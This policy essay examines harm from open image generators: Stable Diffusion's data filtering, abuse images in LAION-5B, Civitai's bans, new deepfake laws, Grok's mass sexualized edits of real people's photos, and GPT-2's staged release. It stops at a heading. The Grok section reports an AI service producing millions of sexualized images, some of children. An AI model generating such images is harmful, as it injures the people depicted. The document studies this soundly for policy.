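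Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022, after removing most sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI had done for DALL-E 2. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque's reason, that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model".

The reasoning for removing adult pornography from training data is sound. Thorn explains that a model can become able to produce CSAM in two ways. It may learn from actual abuse images, or it may combine what it learned separately from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Searching the data for known abuse images addresses only the first, while removing the pornography also makes the second less likely.

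Filtering the training data changes the model itself. A user can leave a safety filter off and have the model's full ability immediately, without extra work. Training on filtered data never adjusts the weights towards sexual images, so a user who wants the model to produce them has to fine-tune it, which takes suitable pictures, computing time and some skill.

This protection is weak in an open model because one person can do the fine-tuning and share the result for everyone else to download. Mostaque acknowledged this and told critics that they could add sexual content back themselves. Like OpenAI, he considered it much easier to add something to a model than to remove it. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base on which users could put their own toppings.

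Version 2.0 was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists, and many users took this for another deliberate restriction. Mostaque attributed it to a new text encoder. Earlier versions had used OpenAI's CLIP, whose undisclosed training data evidently contained many famous names, while the new encoder was trained on LAION's data, which had fewer. If so, some of the protection for public figures was accidental. The change did not protect private people, because users had to add their faces by fine-tuning with either encoder.

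Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made larger and clearly better pictures, and added a tool for making new images with the same depth and layout as an old one. Many users were still angry. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* lists the removal of sexual images and celebrities among the reasons. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Stability AI partly relented within two weeks, releasing version 2.1 with a looser filter on the training images.

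A commenter in the dispute over 1.5 had predicted this in October, writing that restrictions on future versions would only mean that fewer people upgraded. A report in the AI Incident Database cites Stanford researchers who likewise concluded a year later that 1.5 remained popular for explicit pictures after "widespread dissatisfaction from the community" with 2.0. Compatibility was probably another reason. Users had built interfaces and add-on files for the first versions, and many of the add-ons did not work with the new text encoder.

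It is hard to say from this how well data filtering works. Offenders could have fine-tuned version 2.0 but mostly preferred to start from 1.5, which suggests that the filtering put them off. But 1.5 was an easy alternative, and nobody knows what they would have done if Stability AI had filtered the data before the first release in August, when there was no older version to go back to. Thorn doubts that it would have made a great difference, because the models that offenders favoured were versions of 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. It argues that the developers' precautions could have had only a limited effect unless hobbyists took the same care.

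Stability AI continued to add safeguards. Before it released Stable Diffusion 3, a British police unit tried to make the model generate CSAM and failed, according to Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*. This is a good result for the model as released, but the company does not report testing the model after fine-tuning.

### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images, contained links to actual child abuse images.

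Looking at child sexual abuse images is a crime in most circumstances, so Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared fingerprints of the training images with those of known abuse material. He used exact fingerprints, which change if the file changes at all, and PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose fingerprints still match after small alterations. He then searched for the images most similar to each match, and used classifiers to find more. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the American clearinghouse, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

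MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the first segment of the data produced 27 PhotoDNA matches, and that a search for similar images produced 2,773 results. 404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases in total, of which outside organizations validated 1,008. The site also found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that their collection contained child sexual abuse material.

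LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links to produce *Re-LAION-5B*, the cleaned version released on 30 August 2024. It compared its stored fingerprints with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel, so its volunteers did not have to open any of the links either.

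That is about one link in 2.6 million. LAION calls the number an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then, and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But this holds only for images already on its partners' lists, and Thiel's similarity search had found new ones, which outside parties then verified.

The abuse images were so few among billions of others that they can hardly be the main reason Stable Diffusion could produce CSAM. It seems more likely that the model combined what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Thorn also objects to training on the abuse images because they record the worst moments of real children's lives, and because a developer who trains on them uses those children again, whatever the model produces.

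Withdrawing the dataset had limited effect. LAION distributed links and captions, which many people had already copied. Thorn later found what appeared to be the original dataset on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it. Changing the dataset also could not affect models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel therefore called on legitimate platforms, naming Civitai as an example, to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abuse images.

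### Voluntary commitments and the removal of version 1.5

In April 2024 ten companies signed child-safety principles that Thorn had drawn up with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, and the image-generation company Invoke joined later. They agreed to develop models with child safety in mind, make abuse material easier to detect, limit the spread of models that produce it, and publish reports on their progress. Hugging Face helped write the accompanying paper, but neither it nor Runway is on Thorn's list of signatories.

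Version 1.5 was an early test of these promises. In the summer of 2024 two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still offered it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the replies. Hugging Face did not answer directly and pointed to its general safety measures. Civitai, which had signed the principles four months earlier, said it did not know what data the model had learned from. It said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse, though Stanford and Thorn had published such evidence in June 2023.

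At the end of August the model disappeared from its main page on Hugging Face, but the company said it had not removed the model. Harris and Willner treated the removal as an apparent response to their questions, but Runway told the Associated Press that it was a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The page had been up for nearly two years and vanished while Harris and Willner were asking about it, which supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

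People downloaded version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal. Other users then put copies back. One archive page on Hugging Face offers a file identical to Runway's original, and its stated purpose is to preserve an old model for technical reasons. Around January 2025, Hawkins and colleagues still recorded more than 3 million downloads a month.

If the two figures are comparable, downloads fell by about half in five months. The removal may have caused some of the drop, since it broke existing links and forced people to look for a copy. But Flux also came out in August 2024 and quickly attracted users, so downloads would probably have fallen anyway. The figures also don't identify who stopped downloading the model. Somebody with a harmless use for an old model may switch to a newer one, while an offender has more reason to search for 1.5 and may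 well have kept a copy.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Kamachee and colleagues describe the developers and the model-sharing platforms as bottlenecks, because they are few compared with the people who alter models, build apps or make images. Civitai was the most important of these platforms for sexual content. Researchers and journalists had criticized it for years for hosting model variants that depict real people, and it had not banned them even after making its own commitments in 2024.

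Civitai banned variants and images of real people in May 2025, after companies that handled its card payments objected to its content. The ban applied whether or not the material was sexual, which closed the gap that had allowed tens of thousands of "Celebrity" variants onto the site. Civitai also cited new legislation, so the payment companies may not have been the only cause, though unlike its critics, they could cut off its income at once.

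The ban removed the variants from the best-known public site but did not delete the copies that people had already downloaded. Later in 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found a website dedicated to archiving models and content from Civitai and evading its moderation. A move to a smaller site probably loses some casual users, but how many is unknown because nobody has published a count of downloads across all these sites before and after the ban.

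Developers' licences could also put pressure on Civitai. According to an unofficial copy of a Civitai notice, which must date from July 2025 or later, the site would stop running Stability AI's newer models in its own image generator and would remove sexual images made with them, which numbered fewer than 6,000. If the notice is authentic, it shows that a licence can bind a business, but also that little was at stake, since users were making their sexual images with other models and even the affected variants remained available for download.

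### What the law covers

Hawkins and colleagues noted that at the start of 2025 the US still had no federal ban on generating sexual deepfakes, only laws in various states. Britain's Online Safety Act banned sharing them but not making them. European law required developers to mark synthetic media so that others could recognize it, and required platforms to act on notices about illegal content. Labels do little against sexual deepfakes, because a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake.

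President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and expressly includes images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission could begin enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. The first conviction under the criminal part appears to have come in Ohio in April 2026.

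The Act gives victims a way to get pictures removed, which many did not have before. It does not apply to a person who makes a fake and keeps it, or to a developer who publishes a model.

Britain went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, which makes it an offence to create a sexual fake of an adult without their consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. The government brought this offence into force in February 2026, shortly after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The scandal also led to lawsuits.

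Realistic synthetic images of child abuse were already illegal in Britain, but a person could possess a model variant trained on abuse images without possessing an illegal image, because the model is a file of numbers and contains no pictures. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which makes it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI model designed to make CSAM, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The bill appears to have become law in April 2026. It is unclear whether the offence is in force yet, and no prosecution is publicly known.

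The British offence depends on what a model is made for. It covers somebody who trains a variant on abuse images and shares it on the dark web, but not the developer of a general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, even if offenders often start from that model.

The European Union first targeted people who share fakes, with a directive of May 2024 that requires member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent by June 2027. In May 2026, again after the Grok scandal, European negotiators provisionally agreed to add a ban on "nudify" tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban covers AI systems that make CSAM or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. On that timetable, it is only days old and too recent to have a record of enforcement. Of these measures, it comes closest to binding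 developers, but a ban on offering a system is easier to enforce against a company with a website than against an anonymous person who uploads a file.

The table counts the delay in calendar months from August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion.

| Measure | Effective or adopted | Months after release | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of sharing fakes | January 2024 | 17 | People who share them | In force |
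| EU directive on sharing fakes | May 2024 | 21 | Governments, which must punish people who share them | Deadline of June 2027 |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | May 2025 | 33 | People who publish images | In force |
| UK offence of creating fakes | February 2026 | 42 | People who make or request them | In force |
| UK offence on models made for CSAM | April 2026 | 44 | People who make, hold or distribute such models | Apparently enacted; start date unclear |
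| Take It Down Act, removal duty | May 2026 | 45 | Platforms | In force |
| EU ban on "nudify" tools | December 2026 | 52 | Companies that offer or use them | Due to apply from 2 December |

Legislators first targeted people who share images, and turned to the tools last. That order is understandable, because a shared picture has a visible victim and often a traceable sender, and legislators could extend existing offences to cover it. But for more than three years the laws barely restricted the supply of models, and anyone could collect them.

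Regulators have also tried to keep known abuse images from spreading. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has extended its rules so that more sites, including pornography services, must check uploads against fingerprints of these images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. This works well against pictures that circulate for years, but it can't recognize a newly generated picture until somebody has found it and added its fingerprint to the list. Generators can produce new pictures faster than analysts can review them.

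### Which measures changed behaviour

The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from identifiable organisations with something to lose. Civitai kept hosting model variants depicting real people despite years of criticism and a commitment it had signed, then banned them when its card payments were at risk. LAION took its dataset down as soon as Stanford published evidence of illegal material, and spent eight months cleaning it. These decisions are easy to verify because anyone could see what the sites offered before and after.

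Many people responded to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was harder to misuse, by staying with version 1.5. This unwanted result was the clearest effect that any of the measures had on users. Data filtering may still deter people where no unfiltered equivalent exists, which also matters for models with dangerous knowledge of biology, but the history of Stable Diffusion doesn't test this. Downloads of version 1.5 dropped after August 2024, but this is weaker evidence for the value of removing a model because a popular competitor appeared that same month.

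There is no good evidence yet that any of the laws has reduced the number of images people make. The IWF's count of AI-generated still images rose again in the first half of 2026, but most of the new offences were too recent to have had much effect by then. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act should be the easiest to evaluate, since platforms could publish how many requests they receive and how quickly they act. Those figures would measure how long pictures stay online, but not how many people make them.

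## How much of the harm came from open release

If Stability AI and its partners had kept Stable Diffusion's weights private in August 2022, some of the harm would still have happened. Nudify tools already existed, anyone could download an earlier latent diffusion model, and the cost of training a comparable one was falling quickly. Keeping the weights private would probably have delayed an open equivalent of DALL-E 2 by months. A longer delay would have required every other capable developer to do the same.

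Casper and colleagues accepted in 2022 that generators of abusive images were probably inevitable, but thought that even a delay would give regulation and safety work more time to catch up. Later events only partly support this. Britain's offence of sharing fakes took effect 17 months after the release, so a release delayed by a few months would still have come well before the law. Legislators also often waited for a scandal before acting, so a delay might have postponed both the abuse and their response.

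### A method for estimating the added harm

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for estimating the marginal risk of a release. The analyst first specifies who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources, then assesses the risk and defences that exist without open models. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the assumptions behind the result. The paper worked through these steps for NCII. It mentioned CSAM only briefly, but other sources supply most of the information needed to apply the method to it.

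People who make non-consensual intimate imagery are typically individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures or people they know. They need only ordinary computers. Makers of child sexual abuse material range from pupils using a nudify app to dark-web users who train and trade their own model variants.

Before open image generators, fake nudes of adults were already common. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that used older methods to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020. Realistic synthetic CSAM was rarer. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, synthetic CSAM before modern generators was mostly unrealistic, such as anime-style drawings. Open models could therefore add more to the risk from realistic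 CSAM than to the risk from fake nudes of adults.

The older software ran on home computers and had spread widely, so most defences dealt with pictures after they were made. The non-profit Stop NCII, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Hotlines and police do similar work against child sexual abuse material, but these systems miss newly generated pictures.

Shared model variants let people without Photoshop skills make sexual images of a chosen person. Kapoor and colleagues point to several real cases with clear harm, and they warn that the volume of CSAM could overwhelm the police. The added risk is large compared with a photo editor, but compared with a hosted model it depends on how well the host's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that they work.

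Kapoor and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to stop general-purpose models from spreading, because many can run on an iPhone or a MacBook. But they thought a crackdown on variants made for non-consensual intimate imagery was feasible and justified. Civitai partly tested the feasibility of such a crackdown in May 2025, when it banned variants made to depict real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then saved more than 5,000 of these variants and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

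Kapoor and colleagues assumed that people would keep misusing models already released, however safe later ones were, and that some abuse would move to small or encrypted platforms. Both assumptions have been correct so far. They also wrote that developers of closed models can enforce limits on non-consensual intimate imagery, but this is true only of developers who want to enforce them.

They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which looked hard to defend against. This finding was stronger than their findings for most other kinds of misuse. They examined seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps.

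### NTIA's conclusion in July 2024

President Biden had called for NTIA's report in an executive order of October 2023. The agency received 332 public comments. It found that open models increased the risk of CSAM and NCII over both closed models and older technologies, mainly because people could make so much of it so quickly. But it concluded that there was too little evidence to decide whether the government should restrict open weights in general. It recommended that the government gather evidence, monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

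These conclusions are compatible because the second was about much larger models. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and no open text-to-image model at the time had more than 10 billion. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million. NTIA discussed image generators mainly as a guide to what larger open models might do, so its caution about restrictions doesn't mean it found that Stable Diffusion did little harm.

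NTIA also counted only the risk that future models would add beyond that of models already public, since no restriction can withdraw weights people have downloaded. By that standard, the first model released with a capability carries most of the marginal risk, and a similar model released a year later carries much less, even if people abuse both equally. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not alone make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. The rise in deepfake variants after Flux came out suggests that a better model can still add considerable risk.

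NTIA took its definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues, so their agreement on NCII is not entirely independent. The agency also acknowledged that waiting for evidence could mean getting proof of a serious risk only after the model that poses it is already public.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful after one unsafe model becomes available. Many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and a little extra difficulty may put them off. As a comparison, they cite a finding that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because people can buy films and music legally but have no legitimate way to get a fake nude of a classmate. Still, it suggests that many people give up when something becomes harder to find.

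### Training data, weights and safeguards

Kamachee and colleagues trace the harm mainly to a few models that combined open weights, weak safeguards and training data containing sexual images. The evidence isolates the effects of some of these conditions better than others.

The evidence is best for training data, because Stability AI published the weights of three generations of Stable Diffusion but filtered their training data differently. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation on Civitai. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and ratios.

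| Version | Sexual images in training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per other variant | Other variants, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x (2022) | Mostly removed | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| XL (2023) | Apparently included | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images on the site showed a similar gap, with 128 hits for version 2.x and more than 179,000 for 1.x. Most of the difference in variants comes from version 2.x being unpopular for every purpose. It had about 1/200 as many sexual variants as 1.x, but also only about 1/80 as many non-sexual ones. The sexual share of all variants fell only by about half, from about a third to a sixth.

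Filtering may also have caused some of the general unpopularity, as may the new text encoder. Stability AI did not say what sexual content it used to train XL, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that other changes could have contributed. The comparison is evidence that filtering hinders misuse, but it does not show by how much. It also concerns sexual content in general, not NCII specifically.

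No equally good comparison isolates the effect of open weights. DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion differed in all three conditions, so the lack of known large-scale non-consensual intimate imagery from DALL-E 2 cannot be attributed to its private weights alone. A better test would compare Stable Diffusion on DreamStudio, which blocked sexual prompts, with the same model run on home computers, but nobody seems to have published counts of abuse from the two.

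Open weights and weak safeguards are also hard to separate in principle, because users who have the weights can disable or weaken most safeguards. But a model can have weak safeguards even when its weights are private, as happened on a huge scale at the end of 2025.

### Taylor Swift and Grok

Safeguards on hosted models have also failed. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. NTIA notes that they came from a closed model, and press reports linked them to a Microsoft image tool. The case shows that users could make such images with a large company's service, but one incident is little evidence of how often the safeguards failed.

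Grok provides much more evidence. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that Grok's own website had a "spicy mode" for adult content from August 2025. In December (on the 29th, according to The Independent), xAI opened image editing to all users of X, the social network it owned. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, and Grok's account published the result publicly.

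*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify those images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. The reporters conservatively estimated that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women.

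The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualized images in total, and its sampling error is less than one percentage point. The group's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

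The two totals differ mainly because the campaign group counted men and children as well as women, and its definition covered people in underwear or swimwear. Neither total is a count of victims, because neither shows how many images depicted a real person who had not consented. But there were certainly many victims. AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests to Grok for images, and 95% of the posts addressed to it were replies to other people.

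These figures do not establish that Grok did more harm than open models. Grok published its images on X, where researchers could count them, unlike pictures that people make at home. The images on X were also generally less explicit than the ones people made with Grok's separate app.

### What the company changed, and when

X limited image generation on the site to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the report. On 14 or 15 January it announced that it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

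AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around the turn of the year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. A change in who could make requests may explain some of the fall, but the total number of images also dropped sharply. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account afterwards ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

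The limits did not cover Grok's app or website. AI Forensics reported that Grok could still make sexualized images of people on 20 January, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app still undressed real people in pictures. Within about two weeks, the company had shown that it could reduce the abuse on X, but had left much of that abuse possible elsewhere.

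By then several governments had stepped in. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, followed by Ofcom on 12 January and California on 14 January. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok had kept running in the United States with little government intervention.

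Four days later, 35 attorneys general demanded further action, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). They wanted xAI to explain how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove the existing images and act against the users responsible. The DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists another demand, that X let users decide whether Grok may edit what they post.

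### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits over Grok's sexual deepfakes against SpaceX, which by then owned X and xAI, and against several related companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes them as the first by US states over the issue.

Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It also alleges that the restriction to paying users merely made the abuse profitable, and that the companies misled the public about their protections. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the violations, and an order against further ones.

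The company replied that such material has no place on its services. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the users responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards.

No court has ruled on these claims. AI Forensics found in late December that simple, direct requests were enough, which fits poorly with the claim about circumvention. This is evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it does not establish why. X's head of product boasted on 6 January of record engagement, without mentioning the images, so the company may have benefited from the surge. This does not prove that it weakened the safeguards to catch up with rivals. The lawsuits draw heavily on earlier news reports, so they should not count as a separate source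 for the same facts.

If Virginia proves its allegation, the case will show that competition can weaken safeguards without any open release. But the state might win without the court deciding why the safeguards were weak, because it sued under its consumer protection law and accuses the companies of misrepresenting those safeguards.

Kamachee and colleagues describe Grok's video generator as unusual among leading closed models because xAI deliberately allowed sexual content. Grok still shows that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent abuse. It also weakens one explanation of why openness mattered. In 2022, making a fake of an obscure person usually required fine-tuning, which meant having either the weights or a host's permission. With Grok, a user needed only one photograph and a short request.

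Open release probably accounts for most of the explicit fakes made with the new text-to-image models in the first two or three years, since the main hosts refused such requests and most of the known variants came from open models. It accounts for less of the harm once a large host was willing to generate such images. The two shares can't be calculated without counts of the images made on private computers.

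### What a developer can do afterwards

The two kinds of release differ most clearly after something has gone wrong. X changed a running service in days, and every user got the new version. Stability AI could not do this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people were still downloading millions of times a month more than two years after its release. NTIA notes that legal requests to take weights down are more likely to work for large models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. Such requests are among the least likely to work for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

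A company that hosts its own image generator also has records that could help the police, but only if it passes them on properly. Dupré writes that the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material found more than 90% of xAI's reports useless because they lacked key information. Neither a company that hosts its model nor one that releases it openly can take back a picture that somebody has saved.

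A company that keeps its weights private can therefore fix its mistakes, and regulators can pressure it to do so. This is a considerable advantage even when the company starts out badly, but its value depends on how soon outsiders notice the problem. That was easy with Grok because it posted the images in public, and would have been harder if it had delivered them privately.

### What people gained from open image models

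The benefits of open release should also be judged against what people could do without it. Anyone could make pictures with DALL-E 2 from 28 September 2022, so cheap illustration in general is not a benefit of open weights. Open weights added the freedom to alter a model, run it privately, avoid fees and study how it works.

The evidence is strongest for research. Kamachee and colleagues write that most work on making diffusion models unlearn dangerous abilities has used image models. A model protected by one 2025 method resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content but could still learn from harmless pictures. Researchers need a model's weights to develop such protections, and companies that keep their weights private seldom share them with independent researchers. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier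 experiments, whereas a downloaded model stays the same.

About two-thirds of the variants of the first Stable Diffusion on Civitai, some 76,000, carried no sexual tag, even though the site was known for sexual content. This figure somewhat overstates innocent use, because many uploaders of "Celebrity" variants avoided sexual tags. Still, it fits what Willison saw in the first week, when people were building drawing aids and animation tools.

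The commercial case for open release is plausible but has less evidence. NTIA argues that open weights let artists and small firms use advanced tools without paying for a closed model, and let companies process confidential material without sending it to anyone else. It presents these as general benefits of open models and does not measure them for image generators.

Casper recognizes in later work with Kamachee that open models support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Casper and colleagues had seen no fundamental social benefit in general-purpose image generators beyond entertainment, which was too harsh even in 2022. Still, the benefits do not cancel the harm, because the people who benefit, such as an illustrator who saves money, are different from the people harmed, such as a girl shown in a fake picture. Kapoor and colleagues say their method cannot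 weigh the benefits against the harm.

Defenders of open release can also point out that people abuse cameras and photo editors, which nobody proposes to ban. Casper and colleagues answered that "if Photoshop is like a musket, Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle", because older methods needed more skill, time or pictures of the victim. That is true of Photoshop but less true of the Telegram bot, which was easy to use and had already produced images in large numbers. Stable Diffusion mainly added realism and the ability to put a person into any scene.

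The objection shows that misuse alone is not enough reason to withhold a general-purpose tool. But it does not apply to a variant built to undress a particular woman, which has hardly any other use. A policy could therefore target such variants and leave ordinary open models alone, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended. Britain has begun to do this for models made to produce CSAM.

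## Whether the same sequence followed for text, voice and video

The race among image generators may have gone as it did because of who was involved, including an unusually open start-up and a partner that would not wait. Other cases can test this if they are not chosen for their outcome. A fair rule is to include cases in which a developer publicly demonstrated a capability and limited access at least partly for fear of misuse. Four other OpenAI models fit: the text models GPT-2 and GPT-3, the voice cloner Voice Engine and the video generator Sora. Google's Imagen and Parti also fit, but they were part of the same race as DALL-E 2, so including them would count one event three times. Restricted hacking models fit too, though the damage they could do is on a different scale.

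All four come from OpenAI, so the comparison mostly concerns how the world responded to one company's habits.

### GPT-2 and a harm that hardly appeared

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full weights, the training code and the data. According to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected the restriction to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

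OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. According to Synced (2019), it released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected outside researchers, who studied misuse, bias and detection.

The restriction depended on other groups choosing not to release their own copies of the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

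Later that August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2. They had no experience with language models, but adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and trained their model on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google provided. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test collections. They argued that delaying the release made little sense if two beginners could copy the model, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. An open equivalent existed about six months after OpenAI's announcement, and more than two months before OpenAI released its own weights.

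The students also had to rebuild the training data, because OpenAI had not released it. Their dataset stayed in use longer than the model. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Very little of the feared misuse came to light. OpenAI monitored websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to have little technical understanding. Some talked about spam and phishing, but OpenAI found nobody writing code for either. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

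This finding has limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledged. It could not observe skilled criminal groups or governments, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Machine-written text is also hard to recognize, so a platform could have hosted plenty of GPT-2 text without knowing it. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, but that still produces many false alarms when machine-written posts are rare. If 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, it catches 95 of them but also flags 495 human posts, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written.

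GPT-2 could be misused in some ways. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of fake news stories from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI saw the small increase between the 774-million version and the full model as a reason to release the full model.

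A likelier reason for the lack of visible harm is that GPT-2 saved propagandists and spammers little work. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it still needed a good deal of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. People can also write misleading articles without a model. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped develop Grover and also released it in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

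### GPT-3 and a two-year gap

GPT-3 is the clearest case of a model with no open equivalent within a year. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and soon began offering it, but only on its own servers. The company wanted to earn money from the model and said that hosting it would allow a response to misuse. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for access in November 2021.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Smaller open models followed, but the first of about GPT-3's size was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022 to researchers on request. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came out that July, about 26 months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

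Even then, few people could use the weights at home. Solaiman points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run very large models. BLOOM's weights are roughly 350 gigabytes, over 80 times the size of the first Stable Diffusion's. A large model's weights can therefore be public while most people still depend on somebody else's servers, whose operator can refuse them access.

OpenAI found misuse of the hosted model, including spam for dubious medical products. It could close the accounts responsible, as it later did with DALL-E 2.

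### Voice Engine, restricted after others had opened the field

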